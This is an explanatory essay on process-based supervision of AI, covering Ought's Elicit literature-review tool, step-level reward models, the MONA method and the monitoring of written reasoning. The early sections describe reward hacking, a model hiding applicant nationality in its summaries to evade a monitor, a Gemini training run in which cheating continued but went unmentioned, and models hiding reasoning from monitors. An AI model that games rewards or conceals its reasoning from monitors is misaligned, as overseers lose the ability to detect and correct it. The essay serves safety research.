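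The researchers used this reward model to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions per problem. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting. Unlike in the DeepMind experiment, feedback on steps clearly improved the final answers. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran smaller experiments with matched data, and feedback on steps again did better.

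This result supported Ought's hope that supervising steps need not make a system less capable. The experiment showed that feedback on steps trains a model to judge finished solutions better. But the model that wrote the solutions stayed the same, so the experiment did not test what would happen if a model were trained to get high ratings from the judging model.

### Where the labels came from next

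Human labels were too expensive to extend to many subjects. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual substitute, in which a program has a model complete a partial solution many times and counts how often the completions reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the last step of the partial solution gets a score of 0.75.

This is inexpensive, but each step's score then depends on whether the final answer is right, not on whether the step is justified. If a model correctly guesses a formula without any justification, the guess gets a high score because most completions from it will succeed, though a teacher would mark it down. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers use the same approach for agents, because it is seldom clear whether a single action, such as opening a particular web page, was correct.

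The learned judges also had weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that these judges typically failed on problems harder than those in the two standard collections, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticize each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's errors without reasoning any better. DeepSeek had met this problem when it developed R1. With the success of R1 and other reasoning models, feedback on final answers became the main signal for training on mathematics and code.

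Researchers continued to work on judging steps, partly on tasks closer to Elicit's. *PRO-Step* (2026) extends this work to answering questions from retrieved documents. Its judge explains whether a step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it, then gives a verdict. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with fixed checks. Each operation has a specified type of input and output, and a program tests whether a step complies. These checks are hard to fool but narrow. For example, they could reject a drug dose that isn't a number, but they would accept 50 mg when the source paper reports 500 mg.

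### MONA: approval in place of results

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to address tricks that take several steps to set up, which neither the DeepMind comparison nor OpenAI's tested for. Their study is the closest later test of Ought's safety argument.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action's value is its own reward plus all the rewards that follow, *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ and so on, where *γ* is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In MONA, an action's value is *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. Karnofsky and Byrnes had discussed a very similar arrangement in 2023, without experiments.

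In the loan experiment, the model had to base its decision on its own summary of the application, and a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. In the invented data, nationality matched the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. When the application listed her as Welsh, the model wrote that she had "a very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical application that listed her as English, it wrote that her income left very little to spare. In the invented data, the correct decisions were to accept the Welsh applicant and reject the English one. The monitor detected almost none of this, and average penalties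 stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

A simplified example shows why MONA prevents this even though the monitor doesn't detect it. Suppose a summary that passes the monitor earns 1 point and a correct decision earns another. Honest summaries lead to an average total of 1.7 points and coded ones to 2, so ordinary training favours the code. MONA trains the summary only on the first point, which both kinds of summary earn, so it doesn't favour the code. In the experiment, changing an applicant's nationality did not affect the decisions of the model trained with MONA.

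That model also made more decisions that were wrong according to the data. It was about as accurate as possible without knowing nationality, or roughly 70% if it relied on cash flow, while the other model was more accurate. The researchers wanted this loss of accuracy, but MONA would also stop a model from learning a legitimate sign of fraud if no overseer could see its value. Farquhar and colleagues accepted that the method will almost by definition get less reward than ordinary training. They did not recommend it for the agents of early 2025, because these were still weak and used for low-stakes tasks, which limited the harm they could do. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

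Some kinds of cheating remain possible. A model that writes code can look up the expected test cases and return stored answers in a single step. The choice of overseer also matters. If a prediction market supplied the approval, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then reward the encoding without knowing it existed.

MONA keeps Ought's principle that results should not shape the steps that led to them, but drops the requirement that people understand the parts. A step can be a whole turn of dialogue and involve any amount of hidden computation, as long as the overseer can judge the output. Farquhar and colleagues said developers should make steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately, which brings back some of Ought's reason for splitting tasks. They expected this limit to be severe for AI far more capable than people,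 and could not say how small the steps would have to be.

### Reading the reasoning without rewarding it

By 2025 many safety researchers had come to value written reasoning for a different purpose. A reasoning model often writes that it is about to cheat, so a developer who reads the text can catch it. Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, a critical essay about OpenAI, cites a 2025 paper by a large group of well-known researchers whose title calls this a "new and fragile opportunity". It is fragile because training can destroy it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines*, a podcast episode with a writer on AI, summarizes the usual advice that a developer who trains on results should never add training to suppress unwanted thoughts, because the model may learn to hide its reasoning while its incentive to misbehave remains.

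Farquhar and colleagues compared training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. In one run of the loan experiment, however, they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information in its tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before training. The penalty may therefore not have caused the concealment, which makes the experiment less clear support for the comparison.

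An accident at Google later provided better evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

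By a rough calculation, which assumes that the suspicious features track the amount of cheating, 1,000 cases at the start became 1,260 by the end. Cases that the model did not mention rose from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. A developer who tracked only the model's use of cheating words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But Google could compare it with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence in the first run.

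A model's written reasoning can become dishonest even if it is left alone. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the safety organization Apollo, is reported as saying that reinforcement learning on results distorts reasoning by itself. In Schoen's view, the further a model's real incentives drift from its stated values, the more it rationalizes in writing and the better it becomes at fooling a monitor. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any other model as of October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test did not exist yet.

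### Whether Google's accident counts against Ought

Google's model became less honest when people supervised its reasoning, but this is weaker evidence against Ought's idea than it first seems. The model was still rewarded for results, so it could benefit from taking a shortcut without mentioning it. Ought wanted to remove that reward. In the loan experiment, which used the same monitor and the same scores in both conditions, the model hid nationality only when the reward for the decision could shape the summary.

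The text also had a different role in Google's run. A single model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning, because its answer need not depend on that text. In a chain of separate calls, each call receives only the text passed on by the previous one, so a plan to cheat carries over only if that text contains it, openly or in code. Codes are possible, as the loan summaries showed, but a model has to learn them, and it has much less incentive to do so without a reward for the final result.

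The accident does count against systems in the middle of Ought's spectrum, which combine supervised steps with some training on outcomes. Such a system may not be much safer than one trained purely on outcomes. In Google's run, pressure on the reasoning removed much of the evidence of cheating but left the incentive to cheat in place. A developer who can't give up rewards for results may therefore do better to read the reasoning without rewarding or penalizing it.

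The two pieces of advice fit different kinds of training. If rewards depend on results, developers should not apply them to the written reasoning, so that it stays useful as evidence. If rewards depend only on judgements of steps, the model has nothing else to learn from, so developers have to reward the steps. Nearly all the leading reasoning models are trained with rewards for results, which is why the newer advice spread and Ought's did not.

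Even the newer advice depends on models continuing to reason in words. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Marcus warned that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) lists the readability of written reasoning among the things that may depend on the path developers take now. Ought had a similar worry about lock-in, but about the design of a whole system rather than the reasoning of a single model. A system built from separate steps would lose less if models stopped thinking in words, because people could still read what one step passes to the next.

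## Elicit in 2022: a literature review split into steps

Ought wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof" that developers could solve certain complex tasks better by splitting them into steps. It said in its August 2022 AMA that it hoped others would then adopt the approach out of self-interest, whether or not they cared about safety.

Ought's *Elicit*, the April 2022 forum version of *The plan for Elicit*, set two goals for the tool. The first was to greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, both by helping experts go further and by making careful reasoning accessible to everyone else. The second was to be a scalable machine learning system made of steps that people understand, from which researchers could learn how to build advanced AI safely. Ought called these goals "fundamentally intertwined", but they can conflict. If one large model writes better summaries than a chain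 of smaller ones, switching to it helps users but makes Elicit a weaker demonstration of process-based machine learning. Ought acknowledged in the AMA that simply using bigger models might be the best solution to some product problems.

### Why Ought began with literature reviews

Ought chose researchers as its first users because they often care as much about how someone reached a conclusion as about the conclusion itself. It also hoped to learn from the gap between experts and novices. If Elicit could help a novice match an expert's judgement, similar methods might one day help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. There was also demand, as around 30% of researchers who signed up before Elicit had a literature review feature said they most needed help with literature reviews.

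Literature reviews also come with written procedures. Cochrane, known for its reviews of health research, describes a systematic review as an attempt to collate all the empirical evidence that fits criteria chosen in advance. Reviewers first write a protocol, which Cochrane calls a public record of the question and the intended methods. Cochrane also requires them to define the participants, interventions, comparators and outcomes beforehand. *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, a guideline for reporting such reviews, has a 27-item checklist that includes the criteria for excluding studies and every database the reviewers used. These procedures are meant to reduce bias, since reviewers who choose their criteria as they read can easily end up with the studies they like.

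These procedures gave Ought a list of steps to automate and expert work to compare Elicit with. Ought rejected the alternative, which it described as collecting thousands of finished reviews and training one network to write "legit-looking" new ones.

Elicit only partly followed the procedures of systematic review. A systematic reviewer looks for all the relevant evidence, while Elicit summarized the eight papers it ranked highest. Ought told users that Elicit helped with literature reviews but did not automate them.

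### From a question to a table

Byun and Stuhlmüller give the example of a researcher who asks, "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?" Ought described how Elicit handled such a question in an account of the product published on 25 April 2022.

Elicit first removed common words such as "the" and "and" from the question, leaving something like "impact creatine cognition". It sent these keywords to Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and retrieved the titles and abstracts of the top 1,000 results. Babbage, a small version of GPT-3, ranked them by relevance to the original question. A second language model, T5, which Ought had finetuned for the purpose, then refined the ranking. Elicit passed the top eight papers on to the next steps.

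Elicit's ranking models could recognize a relevant paper that shared no keywords with the question, but only if the keyword search had already put it among the 1,000. A paper on "phosphocreatine and memory" might never have reached them. Ought was therefore too generous when it wrote in its plan that Elicit could find such papers. Users could get around this limit by starring good papers and asking for more like them. Elicit then searched the papers that the starred ones cited and those that cited them. Ought planned to replace the keyword search with one that compared meanings.

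For the eight papers, separate models filled in the columns of a table and the details behind each row:

| Information | What produced it |
|---|---|
| One-sentence takeaway from the abstract | A finetuned version of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model |
| Whether the takeaway suggests "yes" or "no" | A finetuned Davinci model |
| Number of participants or studies | A Davinci model that follows written instructions |
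| Intervention and dose | A finetuned version of Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model |
| Whether the study is a randomized controlled trial | A simple classifier that looks at which words appear and ignores their order |
| Citations likely to criticize the paper's methods | A ranking by Ada, another small GPT-3 model, then a finetuned Curie model |

The first column was originally called "Answer to your question". Ought renamed it "Takeaway from abstract" because the old name sounded too strong and did not show where the answer came from.

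Users could also add a column by typing their own question. Aaron Tay, a librarian, tried this in February 2022 and reported the results in *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for academic discovery* (2022). For papers on company forecasts, Elicit correctly named the country of most studies. It left two cells blank where the research covered several countries that the abstract did not list. For papers on the minimum wage, it left three cells blank, although one abstract mentioned "poorer working Americans".

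Elicit made a more dangerous mistake on a question about rapid COVID-19 tests. Tay asked for their sensitivity, the share of infections they detect, but for one paper Elicit gave the false negative rate, the share they miss. If a test misses 20% of infections, its sensitivity is 80%, so a reader who took the 20% for the sensitivity would think a fairly good test was nearly useless. A blank cell would only waste some of the reader's time. Ought said it tried to err on the side of Elicit giving no answer.

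Elicit also could not judge a study's quality, and it summarized bad research the same way as good research. Its search for critical citations partly made up for this. When a user opened a creatine trial, for example, Elicit might find a later paper objecting that the trial had no placebo. But new papers have few or no citations, so the feature helped least with new findings.

### An engine for about ten subtasks

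The workflow had about ten subtasks. Ought's engineers specified which subtasks needed the results of others. Elicit could not start on the takeaways, for example, until it had ranked the papers. A scheduling program spread the work over several computers and ran as much of it in parallel as these dependencies allowed.

This made a large difference because the biggest models took more than a second per query. Filling five columns for eight papers takes 40 calls, which at 1.5 seconds each take a minute if they run one after another. If no column depends on another, all 40 can run at once and finish in about 1.5 seconds. Elicit also displayed each result as soon as it was ready, so users could read the titles while they waited for the takeaways.

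Ought needed this speed for its larger argument too, since few people would wait a minute for a step-by-step system if a single network could answer in two seconds. It wrote that setting up a new workflow would need "near-zero friction" to compete with end-to-end training. In 2022, Ought still had to decide what counted as a correct answer for each new subtask, pay contractors to write examples, have contractors evaluate the model's output, and then improve the contractors' instructions. It hoped that a developer would eventually just describe a subtask, and that a system of models and contractors would plan and do the rest.

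### Teaching a model to write claims

The step that wrote the takeaways is the best-documented case of step supervision in Elicit. Ought began with few-shot prompting, putting a few worked examples in the prompt without changing the model. It then switched to finetuning, which produced even more invented facts at first, but fewer after several rounds with better examples.

Ought did not explain why finetuning initially made results worse. One reason may have been that some of the examples included facts missing from their abstracts. Suppose a contractor who knows the subject writes that creatine improves memory in vegetarians, though the abstract never mentions diet. The model is not given the contractor's outside knowledge, so finetuning on this example would train it to write takeaways with facts that aren't in the abstract. This would also explain why higher-quality datasets helped.

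OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) describes the gains more favourably. Compared with prompting, Elicit's finetuned model gave results that were 24% easier to understand, 17% more accurate and 33% better overall. OpenAI was promoting its finetuning service and did not explain how these improvements were measured. The figures don't necessarily contradict Ought's account, since they may come from one of the later, better models.

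In April 2022, about 10% of the takeaways still misrepresented their abstracts, and a user saw eight at a time. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the eight is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Ought advised users to open each row and check it against the abstract or the full paper.

Even so, this work shows why Ought liked supervising steps. A contractor can compare a takeaway with its abstract without knowing whether creatine improves cognition. When the takeaway is wrong, developers know which model to retrain and can do so without changing the ranking. But eight faithful takeaways will still mislead the user if the top-ranked papers are unrepresentative.

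A reader of the plan worried that a wrong figure from a biomedical paper could be dangerous. Ought replied with techniques it expected to need, including having several models vote, training on examples designed to cause errors, and reinforcement learning from human preferences. This last technique carries some of the risk Ought saw in outcome-based training, but the risk is smaller when the output is one sentence that raters can check against an abstract.

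### The plan for caffeine and longevity

In the 2022 product, Ought's developers had fixed the order of the steps. The lab wanted Elicit to design a process for each question itself, and illustrated this with "How does caffeine affect longevity?" The example was a plan and not a feature that users had. Elicit would propose to:

1. Find the 1,000 papers most likely to contain relevant information, even if only indirectly.
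2. Keep those published after 2015.
3. Read their titles and abstracts to find the most relevant randomized controlled trials related to longevity.
4. Keep studies with at least 100 participants.
5. Keep studies of humans.

The researcher could change the search, the collection of papers or the minimum sample size, or add steps. Once Elicit had finished, they could look at the result of each step.

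A researcher should certainly change this process, because step 3 would throw out studies that follow coffee drinkers and non-drinkers without assigning anyone to either group. Most of the useful evidence on people is likely to come from such studies, since a trial that directly tested whether caffeine lengthens life would have to control people's caffeine intake for decades, which is hardly feasible. Ought presumably didn't intend this flaw, but it supports the lab's case for readable steps, because an epidemiologist can spot it before the search begins. It also shows the limits of that case, because a beginner who has learned that randomized trials are the best evidence might approve the process and conclude that hardly anyone has studied the question.

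Ought's other example was a user who asks about a paper, "What was the effect?" If the study covers two groups of people, two doses and three outcomes, there are 12 effects, and a one-sentence answer will leave out most of them. Elicit would list the combinations, find the size and statistical significance of each effect, then summarize them or show only the relevant ones. This would often require the full text, but most of Elicit's columns in April 2022 used only the abstract. Ought worked on questions about full papers in its 2023 experiments.

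### Who used Elicit, and what Ought expected next

In April 2022, after Ought had worked on the literature review feature for about seven months, Elicit had more than 1,500 monthly users. Over 150 of them used it on more than five days a month. In a February survey, 45% of respondents said they would be "very disappointed" if Elicit went away, compared with the 40% that technology companies aim for. By August, according to Ought, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month, over six times as many as in April. Users said it saved them one or two hours a week.

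These figures show that people found Elicit useful, but not that they reasoned better with it. People who answer a survey also tend to like the product more than those who don't. In the February survey, respondents rated Elicit's usefulness at 7.8 out of 10 for finding papers and 7.1 for defining research questions. It helped less with understanding papers and conducting systematic reviews, where splitting up the reasoning should matter most. Ought described Elicit's effect so far on the world's reasoning as "understandably small".

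The roadmap was much more ambitious. Ought planned for Elicit to be the best literature review assistant by the end of 2022 and to demonstrate complex reasoning through decomposition. In 2023 Elicit would automate many other research tasks, such as planning and exploring a subject, and in 2024 users would automate workflows they designed themselves. From 2025 Elicit would transform "any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions." Meanwhile, Ought was building a search engine for 200 million abstracts and 66 million full papers.

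### The experiments Ought promised

Several of Ought's planned projects would have tested its ideas more directly than user numbers could. Ought wanted to build a prototype of debate and try it on scientific claims. In debate, a proposed safety method, AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Ought also planned to improve automatic decomposition, as in the caffeine example, and to add verifier models, which check the work of other models.

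A verifier might read an abstract and a takeaway and judge whether the abstract supports the takeaway. Ought hoped this would be easier than writing the takeaway. Suppose 100 of 1,000 takeaways are wrong, and a verifier rejects 80 of those along with 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 875 takeaways, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%. But the verifier would pass a takeaway that accurately reports a benefit and omits that only elderly patients had it. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment had similar trouble noticing omissions.

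To measure Elicit's effect on people, Ought suggested a randomized controlled trial in which some participants would do research tasks with Elicit and others without it. By August it said only that it would probably run something like this "at some point". Such a trial could show that Elicit helps researchers, but not that splitting tasks is the reason. Testing that would require a third group using a comparable tool trained end to end.

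Another idea was to have people with different levels of expertise write systematic reviews with Elicit, and see whether the results were indistinguishable from experts' reviews. This test has the same weakness Ought saw in training on finished reviews, because a review can look expert and still be wrong. A better comparison would check which studies each review missed and whether it correctly reported the results of the studies it included.

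### How process-based the product was

Elicit came closest to Ought's definition in how it combined its parts. Ought did not train them together on one overall score, so training could not change the model that wrote takeaways to suit the one that classified them as "yes" or "no". Most parts also had a job that a user could understand and check.

The ranking is the main exception. It removed 992 of the 1,000 papers using relevance scores, and a user can't tell from these scores why a paper ranked ninth. Ought had proposed that a process-based search engine split this judgement into separate questions, but Elicit did not do so, even though every later step depended on the ranking.

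Supervision of the other steps was uneven. The claim-writing model went through several rounds of correction, and by August contractors were evaluating Elicit's results and users could mark wrong answers with a thumbs down. But as late as November, according to Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022), the lab had no infrastructure for recording all of Elicit's model calls. Without a record of each step's input and output, a developer who hears of a wrong answer may be unable to find out which step caused it.

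The models used in the steps also came largely from outside Ought. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 end to end to predict text. That is less worrying than training a whole research assistant on user ratings, because predicting text from the web doesn't reward a model for pleasing the readers of a review. But it helps explain the invented facts, since a model trained to continue text plausibly will not necessarily stick to the abstract it is given. Ought could correct this only by finetuning and prompting a model whose inner workings it did not understand.

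Ought also had the idea of training a single model to replace an expensive chain of steps, using the results of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 recorded runs. This is the "distillation" in Christiano's Iterated Distillation and Amplification. The new model would be trained to imitate a process that people had checked, rather than to get high user ratings. But it would also learn to imitate any mistakes left in the recorded results, and users could no longer trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it.

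## The 2023 experiments in improving Elicit step by step

By the end of 2022, Elicit could answer questions about the full text of a paper. Ought had prepared about 20 such questions, but the answers were often wrong. In a test on 20 clinical trials that used a placebo (a dummy treatment for comparison), Elicit's method described the placebo correctly for only five. In January 2023, Reppert and colleagues reported how they had tried to fix such errors while keeping every step readable. They had looked at 35 earlier papers and tools and found many ways to split a task for a language model, but little advice on building a working product from the pieces.

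### A loop of five steps

They called their workflow iterated decomposition. For the task of describing a placebo, it goes like this:

1. Start with a minimal decomposition. The program might find the most relevant section of the paper, then have a language model describe the placebo from that section.
2. Run the program on papers for which the developer already has the right answers.
3. Score the results, either by hand or with a language model.
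4. Find the step that failed. If a description is wrong, the program may have picked the wrong section, or it may have picked the right one and misread it.
5. Improve that step by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording its prompt. The program might first list every experiment in the paper, for example, and then ask about each one separately.

The developer then goes back to step 2, and stops when the results are good enough or the time and money run out.

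Step 4 determines whether the work in step 5 will help. A better prompt for describing placebos is useless if the program never found the paragraph about the placebo. But a program that reads a whole paper may call the model hundreds of times, and the final answer doesn't show which call went wrong.

### ICE and the Primer

Ought wrote the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE, to make the failing step easier to find. ICE is an open-source Python library that records every call in a language-model program, with its inputs and outputs, as an execution trace. It displays the trace in a web browser in three ways. A tree shows which call led to which. A table lists all calls of one kind, so a developer can sort 60 judgements about 60 paragraphs and look at the odd ones. A third pane shows a single call in full and colours the parts of the prompt that the program filled in, so a developer can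 easily notice when it inserted the wrong paragraph.

The project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Interactive Composition Explorer*, separates "recipes" from "agents". A recipe is a plan for splitting a task. An agent does one piece of the task without knowing which recipe it belongs to, and remembers nothing from one piece to the next. People can also do the pieces, alone or with a model's help. A recipe is sound if people doing each piece well in isolation would produce a good overall answer. This rule applies factored cognition to programming, and the same recipe could in principle run with Ought's old human participants or with GPT-3.

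Ought (2022) released ICE in October, together with the *Factored Cognition Primer*, and hoped that outsiders would contribute recipes. The tutorial starts with a single question to a model and works up to debates, model-generated subquestions, checks on individual reasoning steps, and web search. Stuhlmüller and colleagues chose techniques that they expected to stay useful as models improved. *langchain-visualizer* adapts ICE's viewer for LangChain, another library for chaining model calls. ICE remained a small project, and in 2025 its documentation still carried a warning that any part of it might change without notice.

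### One paragraph per question

Elicit answered questions about papers using a method that Reppert and colleagues call select-then-generate. First, the model monoT5 ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance to the question. Then text-davinci-002 received the top paragraph and either answered from it or replied that the excerpt didn't mention the answer.

The answer depends on that one paragraph. For a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis, the ranking picked a passage that compared deaths and days in intensive care between "the vitamin C group and the placebo group". This is clearly relevant to a question about the placebo, but it doesn't identify the placebo. The second model never received the passage that did, which described it as a 5% solution of dextrose in water.

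The tutorial's version of the method uses three paragraphs. Ought's *Answering given paragraphs* notes in one exercise that any fixed number will sometimes waste space in the prompt and sometimes overflow it. In another exercise, it suggests showing the model two paragraphs at a time and asking which better answers the question. Both ideas reappear in the experiments.

### Did the trial use a placebo?

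In the first study, Ought's programs had to determine whether a trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Reviewers need to know this because patients who realize they are getting no treatment may behave differently or report different symptoms. Ought picked the task partly because it was fairly easy. It tested the programs on trials it had not used to develop them.

| Method | Said correctly whether there was a placebo (48 trials) | Described the placebo correctly (20 trials) |
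|---|---|---|
| Elicit's select-then-generate | 71% | 25% |
| As much of the paper as fits into one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Keyword rules | 94% | 10% |
| Final decomposition | 98% | 65% |

All 14 trials that Elicit's method misclassified had used a placebo. In ten of them, the chosen paragraph contained no sign of one. In the other four, the paragraph mentioned a placebo without describing it fully, and the second model did not conclude that the trial had used one. The 71% accuracy also makes the method look better than it was. A program that always answered "no placebo" would have scored 58% if the 20 trials with a placebo to describe were the only placebo trials among the 48.

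When Reppert and colleagues read such papers themselves, they noticed that the papers nearly always describe their trial arms (the groups that receive different treatments), and that one arm is usually recognizable as the placebo arm. They also noticed that evidence about the placebo tends to appear in many paragraphs, some of which contradict each other. They therefore gave the program two branches. One finds and describes the arms, then checks whether any of them is a placebo, much as a human expert would. The other checks whether each paragraph indicates a placebo and combines the answers. To describe the placebo, the program ranks the paragraphs by comparing them in pairs and writes its answer from the best few.

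The improvement over Elicit's method is too large to be luck for classification (p = 0.0004) and probably for description as well (p = 0.025). The evidence that the new method describes better than the single long prompt is weaker. It got 13 of 20 descriptions right, and the long prompt got 6 (p = 0.06).

The comparison with keyword rules is more awkward for Ought. The rules return "no placebo" if the paper contains a term such as "open-label", which means that participants knew what they were getting. Otherwise, if a word like "placebo" appears anywhere, they return "placebo" and the first sentence that contains the word. The rules got 45 of the 48 trials right, while a decomposition that can need hundreds of model calls got 47. The rules would wrongly return "placebo" for a paper on peer support groups that lists "the absence of an attention-placebo control condition" among its limitations.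 But papers like that were evidently rare in the sample, so the decomposition's 98% shows little about how well it could reason.

Descriptions are a better test, since the rules got only two of them right. Elicit's method started with a low score on them. In 14 of its 15 failures, it had concluded that there was no placebo and so did not try to describe one. Reppert and colleagues add that it would have failed on these anyway, because the paragraph it had chosen didn't contain the description.

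### A wrong step inside a right answer

The paper includes a simplified trace of the final program at work on the azithromycin trial that also serves as the tutorial's example. Keenan, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa*, report that they assigned 1,533 communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania to receive either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo for their young children. The branch based on trial arms ran as follows:

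1. The program asked which of two paragraphs better described the trial arms. Paragraph 12, on how the researchers assigned the communities, beat paragraph 7, on earlier campaigns against the eye disease trachoma. More such comparisons produced a ranking.
2. From the best paragraphs, the model named the arms "Azithromycin" and "Placebo".
3. It described the second arm as communities that received the vehicle of the azithromycin suspension, meaning the liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle.
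4. Asked whether any of the arms looked like a placebo, it answered "Yes".
5. Asked whether participants could tell which arm they were in, it again answered "Yes".
6. A fixed rule then changed the branch's verdict to "Unclear", because a placebo that participants can recognize doesn't do its job.

The answer in step 5 is wrong. Keenan and colleagues kept participants, observers and investigators from knowing who got the drug and who got the placebo, and the two looked the same. The model's own description in step 3 was enough to show the error, since it mentioned the identical bottle.

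The other branch reached the paragraph that describes the placebo's contents and labels, and correctly answered "Yes". The program returns "Yes" overall if one branch answers "Yes" and the other doesn't contradict it. "Unclear" doesn't contradict "Yes", so the final answer was right.

A developer who looked only at final answers would therefore have counted this run as a success. The mistake is easy to see in the trace, and the list of similar calls shows that it recurred. Each time this branch thought it had found a placebo arm, it went on to conclude that patients could perhaps work out which treatment they were getting, so its verdict became "Unclear". Nearly all of the rise from 71% to 98% thus came from the cruder method of asking about every paragraph, rather than from the branch modelled on how experts read a trial.

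The trace doesn't show why the model made the mistake. The model may have misunderstood the question, or it may have assumed that people in an arm called "Placebo" would know its name. A developer would have to try other wordings to find out. Reppert and colleagues kept the faulty branch in the final program. Their workflow gave them little reason to repair it, because the program already got 47 of 48 trials right and a repair could have corrected one more at most. Uesato and colleagues had found that models trained on results gave many right answers with faulty reasoning. Here the same problem remained in a program whose steps a person had designed and read, because that person used the final score to decide where to look for mistakes.

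The successful branch also has a weak point. In the simplified version, it answers "No" if any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, whatever the other paragraphs indicate. If the model wrongly answered "No" for 1% of paragraphs, the chance of at least one wrong "No" in a 60-paragraph paper on a placebo trial would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The program made only one error on the whole test set, so the real rate must have been far lower. But the rule works only if the model almost never makes that particular mistake, and the same program would probably do much worse on a question that the model finds harder.

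### The "not mentioned" score

For the second study, Reppert and colleagues needed a method that would work for many questions, and they based it on the prompt that Elicit already used. That prompt includes an instruction to reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" if the model can't answer. They gave text-davinci-002 each paragraph in turn and measured the probability it assigned to this sentence. If the probability is low, the paragraph probably contains an answer.

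The score for a paragraph is

exp( (1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) ),

where *t* is the number of tokens in the sentence, the sum runs over those tokens, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to token *xᵢ* after the prompt and the earlier tokens. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities: multiply all *t* of them and take the *t*-th root. It is also the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how much a text surprises a model.

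Suppose the sentence has four tokens. After a paragraph on the trial's funding, the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, so the score, which is the fourth root of their product, is also 0.9. After a paragraph that reports how many patients dropped out, the model is more likely to start with a number, so it gives the first token only 0.1. Given that token, the other three still get 0.9 each. The product is 0.0729, which makes the score 0.52. The program ranks the second paragraph above the first because its score is lower.

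One cut-off worked reasonably well for all questions, so the program could keep every paragraph that passed, however many there were, and give them to the answering step in their original order. The method needed no training for a new question. It was also better than monoT5 at distinguishing similar paragraphs. When a question was about one arm of a trial, monoT5 often chose a paragraph about another arm. To see why a paragraph had passed, a developer could look at the answer the model would have given instead of "not mentioned".

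Ought also finetuned a small model to pick out the relevant paragraphs, and it worked about as well. But finetuning required experts to check examples for each kind of question, and the resulting model was harder to interpret. In this case, Ought could choose the more interpretable method without losing much accuracy.

### Who stayed in the trial?

The second study was about what happened to the participants in randomized controlled trials. Medical journals have a standard diagram for reporting this, but by Ought's estimate only about half of recent trials include one, and it is often incomplete. The program had to name each experiment in a paper, name its arms, and describe adherence in each arm, meaning how many people followed the treatment and how many dropped out. If half the patients stopped taking a drug, a weak result may be due more to their stopping than to the drug itself.

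Reppert and colleagues tried several changes to both steps of select-then-generate, and later tested some of them on QASPER, a public collection of questions about language-processing papers. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the number of test items in brackets.

| Method | Experiments (50) | Trial arms (50) | Adherence (135) | QASPER (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit's select-then-generate | 40% | 55% | 53% | 38% |
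| With "not mentioned" selection | 55% | 78% | 61% | 55% |
| The same, plus pruning | 60% | 70% | 54% | 53% |
| The same, plus added context | 65% | 75% | 54% | not tested |
| The same, plus worked examples for selection | 65% | 72% | 55% | not tested |
| The same, plus worked examples for answering | 70% | 86% | 70% | 69% |

(A score of 55% can't come from 50 items marked simply right or wrong, so the graders may have given partial credit or marked fewer items.)

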